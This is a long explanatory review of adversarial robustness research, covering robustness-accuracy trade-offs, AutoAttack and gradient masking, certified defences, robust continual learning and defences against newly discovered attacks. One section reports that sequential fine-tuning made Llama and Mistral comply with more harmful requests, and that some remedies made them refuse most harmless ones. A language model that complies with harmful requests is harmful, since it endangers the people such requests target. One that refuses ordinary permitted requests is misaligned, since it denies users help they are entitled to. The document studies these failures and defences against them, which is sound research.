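The need for more examples also depends on the data. In a second problem, every value is either 1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to become robust, but a classifier that first rounds each value back to 1 or −1 does not, because rounding removes small changes. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or white, which may be why robustness is easier to achieve there.

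The experiments fit this account. Under attack, the network that Schmidt and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 correctly classified nearly all its training images but only 47% of the test images. On photographs of house numbers, clean accuracy stopped improving with more data well before robust accuracy did.

### Is the loss of accuracy inevitable?

More data may not be enough to achieve both accuracy and robustness. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a problem in which no classifier can have a high degree of both, however many examples it learns from.

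The label y is 1 or −1. One feature is reliable and equals y 95% of the time. The other d features are weak, and each follows a bell curve with mean ηy and standard deviation 1. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, a single one is almost useless for predicting y, but their average is usually within about 0.01 of 0.03y. The sign of that average matches y more than 99% of the time.

An attacker with ε = 0.06 can shift the average of every weak feature from 0.03y to −0.03y, which is the average for the other class. This reduces the accuracy of the classifier that averages the weak features to below 1%. A classifier that uses only the reliable feature remains 95% accurate under this attack, but it cannot exceed 95% on clean data.

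Every other classifier faces the same conflict between clean and robust accuracy. An attacked example whose reliable feature is right looks just like an unaltered example of the other class whose reliable feature is wrong, so a classifier that gets one right gets the other wrong. Such unaltered examples make up 5% of the data. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can misclassify at most a fifth of them, so it can correctly classify at most a fifth of the matching attacked examples. Those make up 95% of all attacked examples, which limits robust accuracy to 19%. With 96% clean accuracy, the limit is 76%.

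*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that this attack does not produce proper adversarial examples. In the case it examines, the reliable feature already points to the wrong class and the attacker reverses the weak one, so all the evidence favours that class and an ideal classifier should change its answer. The objection is strong because an adversarial example is supposed to keep its true class. A photograph altered by 8/255 usually keeps its class, at least to a human viewer.

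Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, asked whether classes in real image datasets are close enough to make accuracy and robustness conflict. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any one pixel value. The closest CIFAR-10 training images from different classes were 0.212 apart, nearly seven times the usual ε of 0.031. In the house-number dataset, the smallest distance was 0.094, about three times ε, after they excluded three faulty images.

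If classes are more than 2ε apart, a classifier that chooses the class nearest to the input is both robust and perfectly accurate. A CIFAR-10 image altered by 0.031 would still be at least 0.18 from every image of another class, so the classifier's answer could not change. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy comes from current training methods and is not inherent. They found large gaps between training and test accuracy in the robust methods, and narrowed some of these gaps with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

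The proof is limited because its ideal classifier needs the distance to every possible image of a class, which no finite training set provides. Separation also does not make the classes easy to learn. It is a weak condition, since two images count as far apart if just one of their 3,072 values differs enough.

The two results are compatible because the classes overlap in Tsipras and colleagues' problem but apparently do not in the image datasets. Tsipras and colleagues also allow that a perfect robust classifier might exist for a benchmark even if networks in practice depend on fragile features. In their experiments, adversarial training improved clean accuracy when training data were scarce, particularly on MNIST, and reduced it on the full datasets. The trade-off is well established for the methods tested on photographs, but nobody has shown that it is unavoidable.

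### How defences came to be overrated

A failed attack does not show that a model is robust, because a different attack might succeed. Robust accuracy measured by an attack is therefore an upper limit on the true figure, and a weak attack can make a defence look more robust than it is.

A defence can weaken PGD by accident. Suppose a three-class network gives an image logits of 4, 1 and 0, and the first class is correct. Multiplying all the logits by 100 changes none of the network's decisions, but it lowers the probability of the second class to about 10⁻¹³⁰, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The cross-entropy loss and its gradient are then zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. Researchers call this gradient masking.

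Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, address the problem with a different loss:

DLR = −(z_y − the largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

The loss equals −0.75 for logits of 4, 1 and 0 and also for 400, 100 and 0, so scaling the logits does not hide a model's vulnerability. The loss becomes positive once the image is misclassified.

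They combined it with other improvements to make AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each defence. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with the cross-entropy loss and one with DLR. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the answer. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and keeps those that help, using only the model's scores and no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

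Under AutoAttack, 48 of 49 models had lower robust accuracy than their original papers had reported, and 13 of them were lower by more than 10 percentage points. One MNIST defence fell from 64% to zero. The table shows some of the CIFAR-10 results, with ε at or just below 8/255.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy as reported | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with additional data | 89.7% | 62.5% | 59.5% |
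| Adversarial training after pre-training | 87.1% | 57.4% | 54.9% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 56.4% | 53.1% |
| Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training | 87.1% | 47.0% | 44.0% |
| Defence with the highest reported figure | 90.3% | 68.7% | 36.5% |

The defence that had looked best was less robust than Mądry and colleagues' original method. Adversarial training and its variants lost only a few points, which broadly supports the conjecture about PGD. Using additional data gave the best result.

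These figures describe the field in 2020, not the best current models. Researchers have since used AutoAttack as a common test through RobustBench, a public leaderboard. By 2022 the leaderboard covered more than 120 defence models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), and listed the best known estimate of each model's robust accuracy beside its AutoAttack result.

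New defences can pass a fixed test without being robust. Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack as a minimum test, and they had to modify it for defences that make random choices. A single gradient from such a defence reflects only one random draw, so they averaged 20 gradients at each step. The modified test lowered one defence's robust accuracy from a reported 40.8% to 18.2%.

*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review by an independent researcher, also describes how diffusion purification failed. This defence uses an image generator to clean an input before classifying it. Earlier tests had computed the gradients through the generator incorrectly and sampled too few of its random choices. The apparent robustness collapsed once both problems were fixed. The review also cites an attack that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences, and evidence that TRADES itself can mask gradients at some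 settings.

A credible evaluation therefore has to include attacks designed with knowledge of the defence. The same applies to language models, where attackers can search automatically for prompts that get past a defence.

### Attacks outside the training budget

Even a perfect solution to the min-max problem protects only against the perturbations in the threat model. Adversarial training therefore makes its own closed-world assumption, because it prepares a model for a chosen set of changes, much as standard training prepares a classifier for a chosen list of classes.

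The most direct way for an attacker to get outside the set of changes covered in training is to make a larger change of the same kind. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network with ε = 0.3 and tested it at other budgets. Its accuracy was as high or higher at smaller budgets, but dropped sharply just above 0.3. Raising ε in training has a limit, because an attacker who can change every pixel value by 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey.

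An ℓ2 budget limits the overall length of the change, √(δ₁² + … + δ_n²), instead of its largest part. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, another common choice for CIFAR-10, an attacker can change a single value by 0.5, which is about 16 times the limit of 8/255. But changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a length of 1.74, far over the ℓ2 budget. Each budget allows some changes that the other forbids, so training against one does not cover all the attacks possible under the other.

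Some changes that people barely notice lie far outside both limits. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel, for example, can change the values along every sharp edge by much more than 8/255. Tsipras and colleagues also mention rotations and smooth distortions, and say that the right set of perturbations depends on the application.

MultiRobustBench, a benchmark that Talluri reviews, tested 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. When the attacker could choose the most damaging attack, accuracy was lower than random guessing would give. This is possible because an attacker can steer a model to a wrong answer every time, even when a random guess would have been right. The result depends on which attacks and strengths the benchmark includes, but it shows that average accuracy across attacks is a poor guide to accuracy in the worst case.

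A developer can add newly discovered attacks to the training set, though only after someone has discovered them.

### What certified defences guarantee

Certified defences use a proof, instead of a failed attack, as evidence of robustness. A certificate for an input x guarantees that the model gives the same answer for every input within a stated distance of x. For the linear classifier above, the proof only requires comparing the image's score with the largest possible shift in that score. An image with a score of 1.5 is safe because the score can shift by at most 0.96.

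A verifier for a deep network can start from the range of values each pixel may take and calculate a range for every unit, layer by layer. If the lowest possible logit of the correct class is still above the highest possible logit of every other class, no allowed change to the pixels can alter the answer. Because the calculated ranges are usually wider than the true ones, the method may fail to certify an image that is safe. It never certifies an unsafe image if the software is correct, but Talluri cites a study that found bugs in three established verifiers.

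Randomised smoothing works with larger networks. It adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class receives a share p of the votes, the answer cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of

r = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ = 0.25 and p = 99%, r is 0.58. Because the votes are a sample, the guarantee holds with high confidence, not certainty. It also does not cover a change of 8/255 in every value of a CIFAR-10 image, because the length of that change is three times r.

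A certificate gives a lower limit on robust accuracy and an attack gives an upper limit, so the true figure lies between them. For the most robust MNIST model that Croce and Hein tested, the certified figure was 93.32% and AutoAttack's was 93.96%, so a better attack within ε = 0.3 could lower the measured accuracy by at most 0.64 percentage points. On CIFAR-10 with large perturbations, they judged that certified methods could not yet match the measured robustness of adversarial training.

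A robustness certificate guarantees that small changes to an input won't change the classifier's answer, but that answer may still be wrong. If a classifier trained only on horses, dogs and cats labels a photograph of a zebra as a horse, a certificate can prove that no small change to the photograph will change the label.

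## Keeping adversarial robustness while new classes and tasks arrive

A robust classifier trained only on horses, dogs and cats has to change its weights to recognise zebras, and the change can undo its robustness. The network can still recognise normal photographs of dogs after it has lost its resistance to altered ones, so preventing ordinary forgetting is not enough. Continual learning can be combined with adversarial training, but the two interfere with each other.

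### Adding adversarial training to replay

In *Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner*, Mi, Tang and colleagues tested the combination on Split-CIFAR10, in which a network learns ten classes of photographs in five pairs. They used simple replay and attacked both the new and the stored images during training, with a budget of 8/255. The table gives final accuracy when the network must choose among all ten classes. Robust accuracy is accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack.

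| Training data | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, ordinary training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All classes together | 91.8% | 79.3% | 0.0% | 50.9% |
| In sequence, 5,120 stored images | 83.3% | 61.9% | 0.1% | 27.3% |
| In sequence, 200 stored images | 48.8% | 28.2% | 0.3% | 17.9% |
| In sequence, no stored images | 19.7% | 19.3% | 5.2% | 15.7% |

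With 200 stored images, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 20.6 points and raised robust accuracy to only 17.9%. When the network had all the data at once, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 12.5 points and raised robust accuracy to 50.9%.

The small buffer preserved very little robustness for the first eight classes. Adversarial training without any stored images reached 15.7%, compared with 17.9% with the buffer, and a network that had forgotten those eight classes could still score up to 20% overall by classifying the last two correctly.

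The larger buffer holds about a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images. With ordinary training, this was enough to bring clean accuracy within nine points of that from training on all the data at once. With adversarial training, robust accuracy was only about half that from training on all the data at once. Adversarial training also worsened forgetting on unaltered images. The average drop from a pair's best accuracy to its final accuracy rose from 15 to 38 points with the larger buffer, and from 60 to 81 with the smaller one.

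DER++, a better replay method that also stores logits, reached 68.7% clean accuracy with 5,120 images, but its robust accuracy was 27.0%, about the same as for simple replay.

### Why attacked images speed up forgetting

Cross-entropy training lowers each wrong class's logit in proportion to that class's probability. An attack lowers the probability of the correct class and raises the probabilities of other classes, often including old ones. Training on the attacked image then lowers those old classes' logits more than training on the clean image would.

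Suppose a network trained to recognize cats and dogs is learning to recognize cows and horses, and an attacker alters a photograph of a horse so that the network is more likely to classify it as a dog.

| | Horse | Cow | Cat | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit, original photograph | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability, original photograph | 81% | 11% | 4% | 4% |
| Logit, attacked photograph | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
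| Probability, attacked photograph | 20% | 20% | 7% | 53% |

The downward push on the dog logit is 0.04 for the original photograph and 0.53 for the attacked one, about 13 times as strong. Lowering the logit is correct here, because the attacked photograph still shows a horse. But the weights that raise it also help the network recognise real dogs, and the training data now contain few dog photographs to push the logit back up.

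Mi and colleagues found that attacked images produced larger gradients than unaltered ones throughout training. Their measurement combines the gradients for all classes, so it is consistent with this explanation but does not isolate the effect on the old classes.

### How a small buffer misdirects the attacks

Adversarial training computes its attacks from the network's own gradients, so the attacks are only as useful as those gradients. At the start of the last stage of Split-CIFAR10, a buffer of 200 images holds about 25 for each of the eight old classes. A network that trains repeatedly on the same 25 dog photographs may rely on details specific to them, such as a patch of background. The attacks then alter these details, and the network learns to resist changes that would hardly matter in a photograph of another dog.

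To look for this bias, Mi and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the gradients of the continually trained networks and those of a network trained adversarially on all the data. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarities were at most about 0.4, and they were higher with the larger buffer. Any two separately trained networks will differ somewhat, so the increase with buffer size is better evidence of bias than the low similarity itself.

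Mi and colleagues call this a form of gradient obfuscation, or gradient masking. Here it weakens the defence itself, not just its evaluation, because the network trains on the wrong attacks.

### Calibrating logits and choosing what to store

Mi and colleagues address the two problems separately. To reduce the push on old classes, they subtract a correction v from each logit before computing the loss:

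z′_k = z_k − v_k, where v_k = −ln(n_k / N) − α_k

Here n_k is the number of available training images of class k, N is the total number of images, and α_k is a constant set by the developer. The correction is larger for rare classes. With 25 images of an old class and 5,000 of a new one, the logarithms in the two corrections differ by ln 200, or about 5.3.

In the horse example, subtracting 2 from the cat and dog logits lowers the probability of "dog" on the attacked photograph from 53% to 15%, and weakens the push on the dog logit by the same amount. The correction also helps when the network trains on a stored photograph of a dog, because the lower calculated probability of "dog" makes the loss raise the dog logit and lower the horse logit more strongly.

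To improve the attacks, Mi and colleagues choose more carefully which images to store. Their method counts how many of the ten steps of a PGD attack make the network misclassify an image. They reason that images with higher counts lie close to a decision boundary and represent their class poorly, so the method stores a random selection of images with counts below five. Counting requires no extra passes through the network, because adversarial training already runs the attack.

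The next table shows the results of adding both remedies to replay. AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks, measured the robust accuracy.

| Dataset, training and buffer | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Robust accuracy before | Robust accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training, 200 images | 28.2% | 35.7% | 16.9% | 18.2% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training, 5,120 images | 61.9% | 64.3% | 26.7% | 30.5% |
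| CIFAR-10, TRADES, 200 images | 22.4% | 43.3% | 15.5% | 18.4% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial training, 2,000 images | 18.8% | 31.9% | 7.0% | 9.2% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES, 2,000 images | 9.5% | 28.7% | 5.0% | 11.0% |

The remedies improved clean accuracy much more than robust accuracy in most of these tests. When Mi and colleagues added the parts one at a time to TRADES with 200 images, calibration produced most of the benefit, raising clean accuracy by 15 points and robust accuracy under PGD by three. Choosing the stored images added only about one more point of robust accuracy.

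### Separating the logits

*Enhancing Robustness in Incremental Learning with Adversarial Training* (Cho, Lee and Kim, 2025) describes a related conflict in methods that use distillation. When an attack makes a horse look like a dog, the classification loss pushes the dog logit down, while the distillation loss pushes it back up toward the old network's value.

Their method, FLAIR, removes old classes from the classification loss. It converts each new class's logit into a separate probability, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and compares it with a yes-or-no label. Unlike softmax probabilities, these don't depend on the other logits, so learning "horse" puts no direct pressure on "dog". The full loss has three terms:

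L = B(new logits, labels) + α B(old logits, old network's outputs) + β D(Δf, Δf_old)

B is binary cross-entropy, the cross-entropy for yes-or-no answers. The first two terms use attacked images, and the second term preserves the old network's responses to them.

The third term is meant to preserve flatness. A robust network is flat around an image, meaning that small changes to the image barely change its output. Cho and colleagues measure the change an attack δ causes, Δf = f(x + δ) − f(x), and D penalises any difference between the new network's Δf and the old network's. For a small attack,

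Δf ≈ ∇f · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

The Hessian H describes how the gradient changes. For a CIFAR-10 image it has about 9.4 million entries per output, whereas computing Δf only requires running the network on two images. Suppose an attack raises the dog logit from 1.0 to 1.2 in the old network and from 0.5 to 1.7 in the new one. The new network gives the original image a lower dog logit but is six times as sensitive to the attack. The third term penalises this increase in sensitivity.

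The flatness term constrains the network only in the direction of the attack, but it seems to help. On Split-CIFAR10 without stored images, Cho and colleagues measured how much the gradients on old test images had changed by the end of training. The average change was 1.64 with plain adversarial training, 0.96 with FLAIR without the flatness term, and 0.58 with full FLAIR.

They also compared methods with 2,000 stored images. In the table, iCaRL combines replay with distillation, and FLAIR+ adds more varied alterations of the training images, such as changes in colour and shape. They again used AutoAttack to measure robust accuracy.

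| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training and stored images | 52.7% | 23.9% | 19.3% | 7.2% |
| Adversarial distillation (I-AdaAD) | 52.1% | 27.1% | 20.2% | 7.7% |
| iCaRL with adversarial training | 57.8% | 25.9% | 36.5% | 8.2% |
| FLAIR | 63.8% | 27.7% | 38.7% | 13.5% |
| FLAIR+ | 61.3% | 30.1% | 38.0% | 14.4% |

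On CIFAR-10, FLAIR's robust accuracy was only about half a point higher than that of adversarial distillation. Cho and colleagues found differences of up to 0.6 points when they changed only the random seed. But robust accuracy on earlier pairs of classes fell by an average of 56 points with distillation and 12 with FLAIR, so much more of the distillation network's overall score came from the newest classes. FLAIR's lead was much clearer on CIFAR-100.

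### TABA and the problem of comparing results

Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Continual Learning*, had earlier proposed a method called task-aware boundary augmentation (TABA). It collects images that the network misclassifies under attack, then blends old ones with new ones:

x̄ = λx_old + (1 − λ)x_new

The labels are blended in the same proportions as the images, with the mixing weight λ between 0.45 and 0.55, so a typical image is about half dog and half horse. Training on such images is meant to maintain the boundary between old and new classes.

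With 2,000 stored images on CIFAR-10, Bai and colleagues reported 66.0% clean accuracy and 19.7% under AutoAttack, compared with 60.4% and 16.7% for iCaRL with adversarial training. Bai and colleagues published no code, so Cho and colleagues reimplemented the method. With λ = 0.5, their version reached only 40.5% clean and 18.5% robust accuracy. It did best with λ close to 0, which amounts to not blending the images, and even then it was less robust than iCaRL with adversarial training.

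TABA may still have worked in its original setting. Cho and colleagues' version of iCaRL was nine points more robust than Bai and colleagues' version, although both used the same dataset, type of network and buffer size. Differences in training details evidently affected robustness more than TABA did, which gained Bai and colleagues three points.

Another experiment by Bai and colleagues supports Mi and colleagues' decision not to store images near the boundary. In that experiment, adding these images to the buffer without blending them reduced accuracy under AutoAttack from 16.7% to 10.9%.

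The results of Mi and colleagues cannot be ranked against FLAIR's either, because the two groups used different buffer sizes and got very different results from methods with the same name. DER++ with adversarial training reached 27.8% clean accuracy on Split-CIFAR10 in Cho and colleagues' tests with 2,000 stored images, but 45.4% in Mi and colleagues' tests with only 200.

The choice of attack matters too. TABA's accuracy in its original paper was 38.4% under PGD, almost twice the figure under AutoAttack.

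### Restricting the updates

Another approach changes the weight updates instead of the loss. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites Ru and colleagues (2024) for the finding that continual updates degrade robustness over time. Ru and colleagues propose a remedy based on gradient projection, which removes the part of an update that would interfere with old tasks.

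In its basic form, projection makes each weight update perpendicular to the features of old images, so a linear unit's output for those images does not change. If the old features are (1, 0) and the proposed update is (3, 4), projection reduces the update to (0, 4).

The projected update preserves the output for the original image but not for an attacked one. If an attack changes the features to (1, 0.1), the update changes the output by 0.4. To maintain robustness, a projection method also has to preserve how the output responds to changes in the input. Projection can work without storing old images, but every task adds directions to protect, which leaves fewer directions for learning the next one.

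### Safety training in language models

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but later fine-tuning can weaken those refusals even when the new data are harmless. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, tested this on two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They fine-tuned each model on code, summaries of German text and science questions, one after another, in all six possible orders, with 5,000 examples of each. They then gave the models 240 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark.

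Every training order made the models less safe. On average, the share of harmful requests that Mistral complied with rose from 52.1% to 68.7%, and Llama's rose from 5.8% to 33.5%. Llama's final rate ranged from 19.6% to 52.1% depending on the order. Training on science questions raised Llama's rate to 10.4% when it came first, but the rate averaged 47.7% when it came last.

The requests were direct and undisguised, so the test measured how much safety training survived, not resistance to an attacker who searches for a prompt that works. Some of the change was a general shift towards compliance, since Llama's refusal rate on a set of harmless requests that resemble unsafe ones fell from 72.4% to about 12%.

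Ruellan and Benavides-Prado then mixed 500 safety examples into the training for each task. Of these, 350 paired a harmful request with a refusal, and 150 paired a harmless request with a helpful answer. One method trained the model on these responses, another trained it to match the original model's logits on them, and a third did both. The table gives averages over three task orders. Over-refusal is the share of the harmless requests that a model refused.

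| Training | Mistral, harmful compliance | Mistral, over-refusal | Llama, harmful compliance | Llama, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Fine-tuning without replay | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Replay of answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Matching the original logits | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

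Matching the logits kept each model close to its original behaviour, including its faults. Mistral still complied with nearly half of the harmful requests, and Llama still refused most of the harmless ones. Replaying the answers made Mistral much safer than the original model, but also made it refuse two-thirds of the harmless requests. Scores on the three tasks were similar across methods, so a developer who tracked only those scores would miss both the compliance with harmful requests and the refusal of harmless ones.

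The buffer's composition also affects the trade-off. In two of the task orders, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained Mistral on both signals with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. Over-refusal fell by 11 to 15 points, but harmful compliance rose by 1 to 6 points.

They also checked whether the models preserved a direction in their internal signals that earlier research had linked to refusal. Matching Mistral's logits left this direction almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity of 0.98 to the original. Replaying answers reduced the similarity to 0.72 but produced a much safer model. Checking whether an internal property is preserved is therefore not a reliable substitute for testing a model's behaviour.

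### Preparing a model for later training

Replay protects a model only if the person who fine-tunes it uses replay. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, instead try to make the original model less vulnerable to later fine-tuning. Their method, fine-tuning robust policy optimization (FRPO), is for reinforcement learning. Standard training maximises the average reward r over the model's responses. FRPO maximises the lowest average reward that any nearby model could have:

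maximise over π: min E_Q[r], over every Q with KL(Q ‖ π) ≤ ρ

Here π is the distribution of responses from the model being trained, Q is the distribution from a fine-tuned version, and ρ limits the average difference between them. The full objective also penalizes moving too far from the model's starting point. The structure resembles adversarial training, except that the harmful change is to the model instead of its input.

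The inner minimum has an exact solution. The worst nearby model gives each response a probability proportional to π e^(−r/λ), so it shifts probability towards responses with low rewards. The training objective becomes

−λ ln E_π[e^(−r/λ)]

A smaller λ corresponds to a larger neighbourhood of possible models. Suppose one model always earns a reward of 0.8, while another earns 1 on 80% of its responses and 0 on the rest. Their average rewards are equal, but with λ = 0.25 the first scores 0.8 on the FRPO objective and the second only 0.38. The second model produces responses that earn 0 20% of the time, and the worst nearby model produces them 93% of the time.

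Sabbaghi and colleagues report that FRPO preserved safety better than other methods through several kinds of fine-tuning. They also trained models on mathematics and then fine-tuned them on code. The models trained with FRPO kept 22% higher accuracy on a mathematics benchmark than those trained with GRPO, the standard algorithm FRPO modifies. FRPO assumes that the fine-tuned model stays close to the original, which is plausible for ordinary fine-tuning but not when someone sets out to remove the model's refusals.

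Liu and colleagues use adversarial training to make learning more stable. Their method, AdvCL, alters the lists of numbers that represent words inside a language model. It has three parts: the first trains the model on the most harmful small changes, the second limits how closely the model's internal signals match the average for the current task, and the third trains the model on examples shifted towards the average for the previous task.

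When a version of Llama with three billion parameters was trained on six text tasks in sequence, AdvCL raised the average final score from 55.2 to 56.6 and reduced forgetting from 3.4 points to 1.5. Adversarial training alone reduced forgetting to 2.7 points, although it had increased forgetting on Split-CIFAR10. One possible reason is that AdvCL keeps most of the model's weights fixed. Another is that the text tasks are so different that their answers compete less than ten image classes do. However, each task had only 200 test examples, so these small improvements are weak evidence.

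### Is the conflict inherent?

The Split-CIFAR10 results suggest that missing data cause most of the loss of robustness. A network trained on all ten classes together reached 50.9% robust accuracy, much higher than any sequential method achieved with the same kind of network. Lack of capacity therefore cannot explain the gap, although a larger network might do better with either kind of training.

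*Enhancing Accuracy and Robustness through Adversarial Training in Class Incremental Continual Learning* (Kwon and Kim, 2023) shows that class imbalance can cause similar harm even when the training data doesn't arrive in sequence. Kwon and Kim trained a tiny network to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points, using either equal numbers from each group or nine times as many from one.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
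|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, balanced | 100.0% | 43.6% |
| Ordinary, imbalanced | 100.0% | 46.2% |
| Adversarial, balanced | 99.2% | 69.6% |
| Adversarial, imbalanced | 93.4% | 52.6% |

The imbalance did not hurt ordinary training, but it removed most of the benefit of adversarial training. Adversarial examples from the larger group pushed the decision boundary into the smaller group, which had too few points to keep it from moving. A replay buffer creates the same kind of imbalance between new and old classes.

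Kwon and Kim's remedy is to train a temporary second network adversarially on the current task alone, then use the altered images it produces as ordinary training data for the main network. On Split-CIFAR10 with 200 stored images, this gave 50.2% clean and 20.1% robust accuracy, compared with 45.5% and 18.4% for adversarial training of the main network. But they tested robustness with only four PGD steps, so their robust accuracies are probably too high. An undefended replay network scored 13.2% on their test, while a similar one scored 0.3% on Mi and colleagues' 20-step test.

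FLAIR+ provides more evidence that data are the bottleneck. Without storing any images, it raised FLAIR's accuracy under AutoAttack on Split-CIFAR10 from 17.0% to 20.5% by altering the training images in more varied ways.

Competition between old and new classes also lowers accuracy. When Mi and colleagues specified which pair of classes each image came from, adversarial training with 200 stored images lowered clean accuracy by 8.4 points instead of 20.6. Robust accuracy was still only 44.3%, compared with 74.6% for training on all the data, so removing the competition did not solve the whole problem.

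Storing more data may not eliminate the loss in clean accuracy. The loss was about 21 points with either buffer size, and still 12.5 points when adversarial training used all the data.

There is less evidence on model size. The main image experiments all used ResNet-18, a fairly small network. Sabbaghi and colleagues trained several language models with 3 to 32 billion parameters for safety, then fine-tuned them on mathematics problems. The larger models kept more of their safety, but all lost some as they moved further from their starting points.

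For an image classifier, the most reliable option is still to keep the old data and repeat adversarial training on the old and new data together whenever a class is added, although generating the attacks makes this much slower than ordinary retraining.

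## Adapting to new attacks after deployment

Adversarial training covers the kinds of change that a developer chose in advance, and researchers keep inventing others. On MultiRobustBench, the benchmark of nine attack types, the best defence classified only 3.3% of images correctly under its worst attack. In *Position*, Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024) cite this figure and argue that no single model is likely to resist every present and future attack. They want defences to include a quick way to update a deployed model. In this setting, the classes stay fixed while new attacks arrive one after another.

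### A grace period for new attacks

Dai and colleagues call their full goal adversarial resilience. The defender sees only the altered inputs that reach the deployed model, and must restore the model's robustness soon after the attacker acquires a new type of attack. Continual adaptive robustness (CAR) is an easier version in which the defender learns how each new attack works, for example when a research group publishes it.

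Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, define CAR using the set K(t) of attacks the defender knows at time t. The loss of the current model h is the average, over all inputs, of the worst loss that any known attack causes:

L(h, t) = E[ max ℓ(h(P(x)), y) ], over every attack P in K(t)

This loss must normally stay at or below a tolerance δ_known. It may rise to a higher tolerance, δ_unknown, for a grace period Δt after the defender discovers a new attack.

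Suppose a company tolerates an error rate of up to 40% under known attacks, and up to 70% for a week after it discovers a new one. If a new attack raises the error rate from 35% to 60%, the company has a week to bring it back to 40%. If the attack raises it to 80%, the company fails immediately. The week begins at discovery, so the company can satisfy the definition while an attacker uses an undiscovered attack for months.

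Retraining from scratch on every known attack takes time, so it needs a long grace period. A fixed model designed to resist unforeseen attacks needs no updates, but it is acceptable only if δ_known is high.

### Continual robust training

Continual robust training (CRT) is a compromise between the two:

1. Train the model adversarially on the attacks known at the start, and deploy it.
2. When someone discovers a new attack, add it to the known set.
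3. Fine-tune the deployed model for a short time, using a rule to choose which known attack to apply to each training image.
4. Deploy the result and wait for the next attack.

The simplest rule in step 3 is to use only the newest attack. Another is to run every known attack on each image and train on the most damaging result, but this is slow. A third, from Croce and Hein, is to pick one attack per batch with a probability proportional to the model's recent error under that attack. If the errors under three attacks are 30%, 45% and 75%, the rule picks them 20%, 30% and 50% of the time.

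The last two rules replay old attacks on the original training images. The defender can always do this, because it still knows how to generate old attacks after learning about a new one. Forgetting is therefore easier to limit here than in continual learning without the old data.

### From a bound to a penalty

Dai and colleagues also wanted to reduce forgetting without running every attack on every image. They started from a bound on the difference between one model's losses under two attacks, L₁ and L₂, where L₁ is the larger. Let r₁(x) be the farthest that the first attack can move the logits of input x:

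r₁(x) = max ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖₂, over every x′ the attack allows

Define r₂(x) the same way for the second attack. For n randomly drawn examples, with probability at least 1 − ρ,

L₁ − L₂ ≤ (M₁/n) Σ [r₁(xᵢ) + r₂(xᵢ)] + M₂ √(ln(2/ρ) / 2n)

M₁ is the most the loss can change per unit of distance between logits, and M₂ is the largest possible loss. The proof starts with one image altered separately by each attack. The two resulting losses differ by at most M₁ times the distance between their logits. By the triangle inequality, that distance is at most the sum of their distances from the unaltered image's logits, which is at most r₁ + r₂. The last term comes from Hoeffding's inequality and accounts for the error from using a sample.

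For cross-entropy, M₁ is √2. If one attack can move an image's logits by 0.5 and another by 0.7, the image's losses under the two attacks differ by at most 1.7. The bound does not apply directly to accuracy, because the 0–1 loss jumps at a decision boundary and so has no finite M₁.

The bound suggests penalising r during training. Adversarial ℓ2 regularisation (ALR) adds this penalty to the adversarial training loss:

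L(h, t) + (λ/m) Σ r(xᵢ)

Here m is the number of training images and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The training loss is still necessary because a network that gave every image the same logits would have r = 0 but be useless. TRADES uses a similar penalty but compares probabilities instead of logits.

A developer can penalise r only for known attacks, so the bound does not limit how far an undiscovered attack can move the logits. Whether stability under one attack carries over to another has to be tested experimentally.

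### Experiments with four attacks

The main CIFAR-10 experiment first trained the model against ℓ2 changes, then introduced three more attacks one at a time: StAdv, which shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their values; ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255; and ReColor, which alters an image's colours.

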